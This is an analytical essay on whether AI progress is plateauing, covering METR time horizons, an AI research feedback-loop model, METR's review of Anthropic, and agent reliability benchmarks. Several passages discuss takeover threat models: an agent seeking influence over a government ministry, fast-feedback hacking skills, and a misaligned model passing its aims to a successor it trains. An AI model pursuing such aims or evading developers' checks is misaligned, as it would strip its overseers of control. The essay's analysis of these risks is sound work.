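In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure for METR. They added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than any in the original suite. According to Newsroom America, they found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. AI capability shows no sign of levelling off on the kind of software work that METR can score automatically.

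### What the objections change

Witkin, the graph's harshest critic, concludes in *Against the METR graph* that it "cannot be saved". Some of his objections affect the height of the curve, some affect its slope, and some affect only how it should be interpreted.

He argues first that the human times are too long. METR recruited its engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Many were working outside their speciality. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR found that its own staff were 5 to 18 times as fast as such engineers on problems from METR's own software.

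If every human completion time were five times too long, a sixteen-hour horizon would really be a little over three hours, but the doubling time would be the same. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach any given level about nine months later than the graph implies. Even an 18-fold error would delay this by only about 17 months.

Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. Experts might not do a one-minute task much faster than other engineers, but they could save a great deal of time on a long one. If the four-minute figure for GPT-4 is right and the sixteen-hour figure is ten times too long, the real increase is 24-fold instead of 240-fold. Over the same three years, that means about four and a half doublings instead of eight, so the doubling time would be some 70% longer. Growth would be much slower but still exponential. METR's confidence intervals do not account for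 this kind of error, because METR calculated them with the human times fixed.

The AIs may also have been trained on some of the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks in the original study, have public solutions. Memorised answers would raise the curve, and would make it steeper if newer models had memorised more.

Witkin's complaint about realism is about how to interpret the graph. Kwa and colleagues themselves listed five ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer scores them, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake is seldom fatal, and nothing much changes unless the AI changes it. On the half of the tasks that they rated "messiest", no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so this result is weak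 evidence about current ones. But the differences make the graph a poor basis for predicting when AI will take over, because a struggle for power would involve rivals, scarce resources, serious mistakes and changing conditions.

Performance on long tasks is also hard to measure. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) judged that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any choice of statistical method, since the suite has only about 230 tasks, starting at one second, and none is longer than 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that month that the latest models were solving almost every task in the suite, so it could hardly distinguish between them, and that the few remaining long tasks were more likely to have human completion times that were estimated rather than measured. The tasks METR added in November ease the shortage of long tasks. However,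 timing people on a task that takes weeks is expensive, so longer tests will probably rely even more on estimates.

The October reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian tests a less obvious assumption in METR's equation, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from METR's results for 26 AIs. They found it close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than shorter ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

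This mostly changes the picture for older models. The graph exaggerated the differences between models of the GPT-4 era, many of which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, METR's method and the new ones give almost the same success curves. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their result makes the later gains look more substantial than the earlier ones. They do warn about extrapolating the trend. Task difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, so the curve could flatten or steepen there for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

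### The Epoch Capabilities Index and mathematics

Another way to look for a plateau is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the assumption that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, both of which are estimated from many scores. This allows comparisons between models scored on different tests, but the index's units have no everyday meaning. The index uses each model's highest score on each test, so it reflects the model's best performance.

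Witkin describes the index as rising smoothly and, recently, faster. That acceleration was still visible in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic appears on this index from October 2025 onwards, probably in large part because AI now helps with the research.

The index rises in a roughly straight line while time horizons shoot upwards, and people on each side of the debate favour one of the two graphs. Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends largely on the choice of units. In METR's equation, a steady rise in α makes the time horizon double repeatedly. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability directly, and the rescaled estimates matched the logarithm of METR's time horizons almost perfectly. A plateau would bend both curves downwards, which has not happened. However, the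 two measures are not fully independent, because both are weighted towards tasks that are easy to score.

The same reasoning weakens the argument from computation, as a rough calculation shows. If effective computation grows tenfold a year and the time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows eightfold a year. Suppose money and power run short, and computation only doubles each year. If the relationship held, the horizon would double about every thirteen months instead of every four. Going from a sixteen-hour horizon to one of 2,000 hours, about a working year, would take nearly eight years instead of a little over two. The figures come from different tests and periods, so the exact numbers mean little, but they suggest that a shortage would cause a long delay rather than a stop, which would leave a long time to improve safeguards.

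Mathematics provides the clearest evidence so far against a plateau. Two of the main objections to METR's graph do not apply to the results Todd described, including the Millennium Prize problem. Nobody had published the solutions, so the models cannot have memorised them. Generations of mathematicians had also tried and failed to find them, so the evidence that the problems are hard does not depend on how quickly a few paid engineers worked.

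They also weaken the claim that language models can only recombine their training data, at least in the usual dismissive sense of "recombine". To find a long proof, a system must choose between approaches before it is clear which will succeed, and this looks a lot like judgment. But AI has an advantage in mathematics that it lacks in most other human activities, because a completed proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it. A system can make thousands of bad guesses, losing only computing time, and training can reward the one that works.

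### Does success on verifiable tasks carry over to judgment?

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, because automating AI research would require AI to choose research directions as well as write code. Models designed evaluations that METR's staff found no use for, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original suite. Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

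However, the models' evaluation designs did improve over the past year, so their judgment appears to be lagging but still improving. There is little evidence of how fast it is improving, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. If a task has no agreed answer, people have to grade it, and they may disagree with each other as much as with the model.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and work. He compared figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal AI use with time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index. By his extrapolation, the best AI on 1 September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which implies a real horizon of about 12 minutes. For Google the ratio was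 177, implying about 9 minutes.

Those ratios overstate the gap because they compare the best AI anywhere with the models the two companies were using. When Naam compared like with like, the ratio fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Extrapolation may explain part of the remaining gap, since 26.7 hours is far beyond the 3.1 hours METR had measured at 80% success in the spring. Naam also discusses the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. An employee can ask for something no engineer could deliver, whereas METR's suite contains tasks that people are known to be able to finish.

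Even after generous allowances, a large gap is likely to remain. This fits what Epoch AI found when it gave models its own work to do, and it counts against forecasts that infer AI's progress on real jobs directly from METR's graph. It is weaker evidence for a plateau, because OpenAI's internal horizon did grow between June and October, though much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

Mythos 5.2 shows the same unevenness within one model. METR rated its verifiable work highly, based mainly on information from Anthropic and on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. But METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain about this. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary, so the summary is not fully independent.

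Research is still easier for an agent than politics. A failed experiment can usually be repeated, and a bad idea doesn't turn anyone against the agent. An agent that wanted influence over a government ministry would have to work out which officials matter, what each of them wants, whom they trust and how a rival would react if the plan leaked. It may wait months to see how an early decision turned out, and even then it could not tell whether it succeeded because of the decision or in spite of it. Officials who discovered the plan would change their behaviour, so the agent could not simply try again.

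This makes the usual training method hard to apply. A model can attempt a mathematical problem thousands of times, but developers cannot run a thousand copies of a country and reward the agent that ends up in control. They could use simulations or strategy games with other AI systems playing the officials, but the model would then learn what works on those systems, which may differ from what works on people. Nguyen and Fithian cite research on a broad range of economically useful tasks in which the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of AI success. How long a software task takes is therefore unlikely to predict how well an agent would handle a cabinet crisis.

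This weakness shouldn't be relied on too heavily, for two reasons. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about politics, business and war before any reinforcement learning begins, so they start with some knowledge of strategy. And parts of a takeover resemble coding more than politics because they give fast feedback. An agent that tries to break into a computer finds out within seconds whether it succeeded, and one that trades for money can check its balance. Those abilities could improve as quickly as the rest of software work while strategy lagged behind. The resulting agents would be very good at gaining access to systems but much worse at deciding what to do with it.

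## Could AI that does AI research speed up progress enough to matter?

In a research feedback loop, AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up the research further. Most stories of a rapid takeover depend on this loop because it could shorten the time people have to notice a dangerous system and respond. Suppose a company takes three months to audit a new model before trusting it with more of its research. If research went ten times as fast as before, those three months would bring two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the company would have replaced the model before the auditors reported on it.

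The use of AI to speed up AI research is often called recursive self-improvement, but people mean different things by the term. METR (2026) found that some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for research that no longer needs people or for growth that is faster than exponential. Recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense has existed for years. A rapid takeover would probably require progress that keeps speeding up even if an AI company adds no staff or chips, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls self-sustaining acceleration.

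### A simple model of the loop

Economists use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a company can get out of a given number of chips, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and λ measures how much added effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

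With human researchers, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does all the research, E grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Replacing E with A gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.75, each doubling takes about 0.84 times as long as the last, so if the first takes 4.5 months, the tenth takes about four weeks. If λ is instead 0.35, each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes nearly a year.

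AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation does not guarantee an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion does not follow if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. In the accelerating case, the equation taken literally makes A infinite after about 28 months. Something would run out before then, so the model can describe at most a limited burst of progress.

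### What the estimates imply

Estimates of λ and β come mostly from the history of software research in fields such as computer chess and computer vision. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses default values of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β, and cites research that put their ratio at about 1.25. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) averages estimates from three fields and finds that λ exceeds β by 0.39. The 4.5-month figure for the first doubling also comes from this paper and is based on recent improvements in training efficiency. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take from that starting point.

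| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (average of three fields) | 0.76 | 18 months |
| 0.25 (accelerating example) | 0.84 | 23 months |
| 0.08 (default values of 0.4 and 0.32) | 0.95 | 36 months |
| 0 (steady growth) | 1 | 45 months |
| −0.15 (slowing example) | 1.11 | 75 months |

Both published estimates imply acceleration, but at very different rates. They are also weak evidence about AI companies, because most of the older research behind them needed far less computing power than research on today's largest models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence for runaway growth as inconclusive. It cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI matching humans.

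Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI research today, while people still do part of the work. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a 1% increase in effort has produced about a 1% increase in efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For this feedback loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

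The actual figure appears to be lower. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By April 2026, when models scored about 16 points higher, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the loop was probably even weaker.

This result is an average over more than a year in which AI went from writing snippets of code to working alone for hours, so it may understate the current return. If half of the speed-up, a doubling, had come from the last four points, each of those points would have been worth 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

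### Would automated researchers run out of chips?

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas by training models on scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company gained a million automated researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might be idle while they waited to run experiments.

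How serious this is depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, companies could easily make up for a shortage of computing power with more research labour. In another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, they could hardly do so. The data cannot settle the question, partly because no company has had a huge supply of researchers and a fixed supply of chips.

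There are some good replies to the objection. A skilled researcher can learn more from a small experiment and discard a bad idea without testing it. An improvement that halves the cost of training a model also halves the cost of experiments on models of that size, though this helps less if each discovery requires a larger model than the last. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, but more slowly, because expansion involves factories, power stations and local politics. Opposition from residents helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

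Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers a middle case in which labour and experiments matter equally. Discoveries then grow with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work nine times as fast to make discoveries three times as fast. Overall progress would less than triple, because part of it comes from using more computing power in training. Cotra calculates that researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace. In this case, the shortage of chips strongly limits how much progress can accelerate but does not prevent it from accelerating.

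Factors other than chips could also limit progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. Agents may quickly find the easy improvements in a piece of software and then slow down. Some software also has a limit on how efficient it can get. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If training has two necessary stages that each account for half the cost, and AI improves only one, total efficiency can at most double until the other improves too.

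In their July note, METR's researchers considered these and similar reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until autumn 2026, nearly all the evidence from inside AI companies came from the companies themselves. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic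 let it use Anthropic's models for free. The team did not try any unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse requests for information.

The main public figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

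The measured acceleration also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump when Mythos appeared could explain the data from public models, but the newer internal models continue the faster trend.

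METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed.

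Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but not what had been removed. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing everything might not settle the argument. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck in chips or data holding Anthropic back. Of METR's findings, this one bears most directly on the objection about computing power, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

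The assessment also showed how late outsiders learn about such changes. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR read a confidential version in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Using that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which became public in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

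METR's result is good evidence that the loop has begun to matter at one company. It also counts against the strongest version of the objection about chips, because AI's help with research could not have doubled the pace if thinking could not replace experiments at all. But the result does not show that λ exceeds β. A company that suddenly gains a large automated workforce will speed up even if ideas are getting harder to find fast enough to slow it down later. Some causes of the speedup also cannot continue for long. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, and that share cannot grow past 100%.

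Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also explains that it might not compound, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain a doubled pace. If the pace kept rising over the next year without a matching rise in staff and chips, that would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop than the doubling itself.

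### Why AI-written code is not the same as faster research

AI companies often describe the loop in terms of code. Walsh (2026) writes in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that AI has reportedly written 80% of Claude's codebase. According to Anthropic's report *When AI Builds Itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

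Even if AI wrote all the code, research might not go much faster. A researcher might spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, 12 hours running experiments and studying the results, and 12 hours deciding what to try next. If an agent did all the coding instantly and perfectly, the same work would take 24 hours, so the researcher would be only about 1.7 times as fast. In practice the gain would be smaller, since somebody has to tell the agent what to write and check the result.

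Faster coding can also help in ways this calculation leaves out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. The extra experiments are valuable if some of the skipped ideas were good, but they compete with other experiments for the same chips.

In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. This is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, which by Cotra's method corresponds to researchers working about ten times as fast, once she allows for ideas getting harder to find. But it does not strongly confirm it, as staff voted with emoji and METR gave the results little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey,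 citing its small sample, its framing and earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

Tests of research decisions are more informative than counts of lines of code, because coding agents leave people to decide what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But METR understood in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

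### What the loop could deliver

The loop requires only the skills that improve AI software, and Cunningham and colleagues think these could improve much faster than other abilities. Progress would probably speed up most in programming, mathematics and hacking, where feedback is quick, and much less in political judgment. Discovering how to make models learn a new task from a few examples, as people do, could close the gap. An agent with that ability would not need thousands of practice attempts to learn how to influence a government.

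Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about how soon advanced AI would transform the physical world. Many people who are not very worried expect AGI soon but think this transformation will be slow. They have a point, because building a chip factory takes more than better research software.

Fast progress alone would not be a takeover. If a research agent found in a week a training method that would have taken people a year, then stopped and waited for instructions, it would still be a powerful but limited tool. For a takeover, agents would also need aims that their developers did not intend and a way to keep control when people tried to remove them.

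The loop could make both of these more likely. A company that is releasing new models quickly has less time to test each one's aims, and it will be tempted to let the current model design, train and check the next. A misaligned model could then pass its aims on to its successor, as Agent-4 tries to do in *AI 2027*, without breaking into anything. It can do this only if the company lets it train a successor. The model's work still runs on the company's chips, and managers can refuse until people have checked that work, although each refusal puts the company at a greater disadvantage when a rival is moving just as fast.

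## How reliable are AI agents, and is reliability improving?

Before a company lets an agent pay its suppliers or train its next model, it needs to know how often the agent will fail and how badly. Most graphs of AI progress instead show how often an agent succeeds in a single attempt, or what it can do at its best. An agent that scores well on either measure may still be too unreliable to work unsupervised.

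### One agent, three scores

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a certain task each time it tries. A tester who lets it try once will report 80%. Another tester might allow four attempts and count the task as solved if any of them works. This is pass@4:

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − 0.8)⁴ = 99.8%

A third tester might require all four attempts to work, which is pass^4:

pass^4 = 0.8⁴ = 41%

Each figure describes the same agent correctly, and the best one to use depends on the job. A mathematician who can check proofs needs only one of four attempts to be correct, so pass@4 is a fair measure. A bank whose agent handles four customers' refunds needs all four to be right. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this kind of work in 2024, as part of a customer service simulation called τ-bench.

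These calculations assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is often untrue. According to Arachne, the best model on a banking version of τ-bench succeeded on 37% of single attempts. With independent attempts at equally hard tasks, its pass^4 would be about 2%, but the reported figure was 21%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed between 41% and 48% of tasks in law, banking and consulting on one attempt. Four independent attempts should have solved about 90% of tasks at least once, but the model solved only 246 of 480, or 51%. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in METR's data, where repeated attempts at a task usually all succeeded or all failed.

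Agents therefore fail largely on the same tasks each time. This helps an owner who can identify those tasks and give them to someone else. But retrying fixes fewer failures than the pass@k formula suggests.

### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The Princeton team divided it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions that engineers already use in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

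Consistency means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. For a task that an agent completes on a share p of its runs, the team calculated:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

They then averaged this over all the tasks. A task where p is 0.8 scores 0.6², or 0.36, and a task where p is 0.5 scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails, because the team deliberately left competence out of the measure. If a support agent gets every refund wrong, its owner can predict that and stop giving it refunds. The team also compared an agent's actions and computing use across runs.

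Robustness is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent completes 70% of tasks as originally worded and 56% of the same tasks when reworded, its robustness to rewording is 0.8.

Predictability depends on whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The main measure is a version of the Brier score:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

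Here c is the agent's confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. A high score requires both calibration and discrimination. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it failed.

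Safety is measured narrowly here, by multiplying the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations and subtracting the result from 1. The team left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that broke no rules on 99% of tasks and did the worst possible damage on the rest would still score 0.99.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and reading files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team ran each task five times with the same wording and also with five rewordings. In other runs, they changed the format of the data or made some of the agents' tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and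 used another AI model to look for violations.

### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench, where the agent works in a closed system with a limited set of tools, and barely on GAIA, where the agent has to deal with the open internet.

Consistency improved little. Agents often completed a task on one run and failed it on another. They took similar kinds of action each time but in different orders, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem.

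Most agents were robust to failing tools and changed data formats, so there was little room to improve. They were less robust to reworded instructions, and the newest models were only modestly better. Rewording did less harm on τ-bench, where a misunderstanding can lead to only a few wrong actions, than on GAIA, where it can lead to an entirely different search.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Better calibration without better discrimination would help users estimate how many answers were wrong, but not identify which ones to check.

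Safety also improved. Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were not severe. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may already be training models for calibration and safety but not for consistency.

The team acknowledges several limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each model ran in only one harness per benchmark, so a different harness might have produced different results. The AI model that judged violations may be unreliable, and other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. Where possible, the team removed most of the deliberate randomness from the models' output, which may have made the agents look more reliable than they are in normal use.

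The consistency formula gives an agent a score of 1 on a task it never completes, 0 on a task it completes half the time, and 1 on a task it always completes. The average score can therefore stay flat even as the agent improves on individual tasks. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because by luck it would mostly succeed or mostly fail on some tasks.

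Errors in benchmarks can also make agents look unreliable. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. With the faulty tasks removed, almost every agent scored better on predictability. Some agents had been confident in correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

Two AI agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks may be safe to use with a few restrictions, but if it fails on a different tenth each day, somebody has to check everything it does. People often object that agents will become reliable anyway once models are capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would necessarily be consistent, but current agents are far from perfect.

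### Other tests from 2026

*TaxBench* contains more than 500 questions drawn from the work of its creator, Rivet, an accounting firm that builds its own AI tools. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 78% on a single attempt and 29% for five correct answers in a row. The second figure appears to be calculated from the single-attempt scores rather than measured, because in each of the three categories it equals the single-attempt score raised to the fifth power (0.842⁵ is 0.423, for example). That calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and all the questions equally hard. If the model's errors are concentrated on the same questions, as on the banking test, the true figure is higher.

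One of Rivet's own examples shows such an error. A client wanted to know whether New York State follows a federal tax break on shares in certain small companies. It does, but three AI chatbots all said it doesn't, and the client was already getting quotes from movers to leave the state. Asking the chatbots again would only have made the client more confident in the wrong answer.

Other failures begin when an agent doesn't notice that it lacks information. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh et al., 2026) uses coding tasks in which a necessary detail is missing or the instructions are ambiguous or contradictory. The best models solved 75–89% of tasks when they had full information, but only 4–24% when they had to notice the problem and ask about it. By late May the best result was around 30% (*HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu et al., 2026). These are pass@3 scores, which count a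 task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Elfeki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can close the gap, which suggests that developers had neglected this skill rather than reached a limit.

Reliability also depends on whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise get a question wrong. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But on the questions it did not get right, the newer model gave a wrong answer instead of declining 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6%. As a result, it gave about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 22 for the older model, even though it also gave more correct ones.

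Long projects are harder still. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 office tasks, such as building a financial model or preparing a board presentation, with relevant facts scattered across hundreds of emails, messages and documents. In June, Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. This standard is strict, since a model that met each requirement 90% of the time would complete only 35% of tasks with ten independent requirements. In practice, Claude Opus 5, released in July, passed only 58% of the individual checks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

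Newer models have improved on that. In early December, the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* showed Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 128 to 158 points ahead of Claude Opus 5. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, which only compare models with each other. They show clear progress since July, but not how many tasks the newest models complete without a mistake.

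The best evidence on the newest models comes from much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test published in November, has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The weakest of the twelve models in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison scored 19%.

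This wide range suggests that better models can be much more reliable, at least on simple questions. The test is less useful for estimating how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters less to an agent that works with text and code. The test also uses single questions, so it doesn't show how a mistake in one step affects the next.

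### How errors accumulate

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error. Over 100 steps the chance falls to 37%:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose that the agent, or a program checking its work, catches and fixes nine errors in ten. Only one step in a thousand then contains an error that survives, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises to 90%:

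0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Recovering from errors can therefore matter more than avoiding them. The online shop's repair agent could get its first correction wrong and still succeed, because the tests would reveal the problem, but an agent that sent a customer the wrong refund might never detect the mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same at every step, but the risk can grow as an agent's history gets longer. In one test that Arachne cites, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 96% of the time when given about 8,000 tokens (fragments of words) of material, but only 15% when given 256,000.

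In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. It treats an agent like a radioactive atom, which has the same chance of decaying in every hour. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, then:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would have about a 4% chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. It would have a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 32-hour one. The table shows the longest task it could complete at higher success rates. The last column instead uses METR's type of curve, with the same slope (β) of 0.6 as the earlier example.

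| Chance of success | Ord's half-life model | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 14 minutes |
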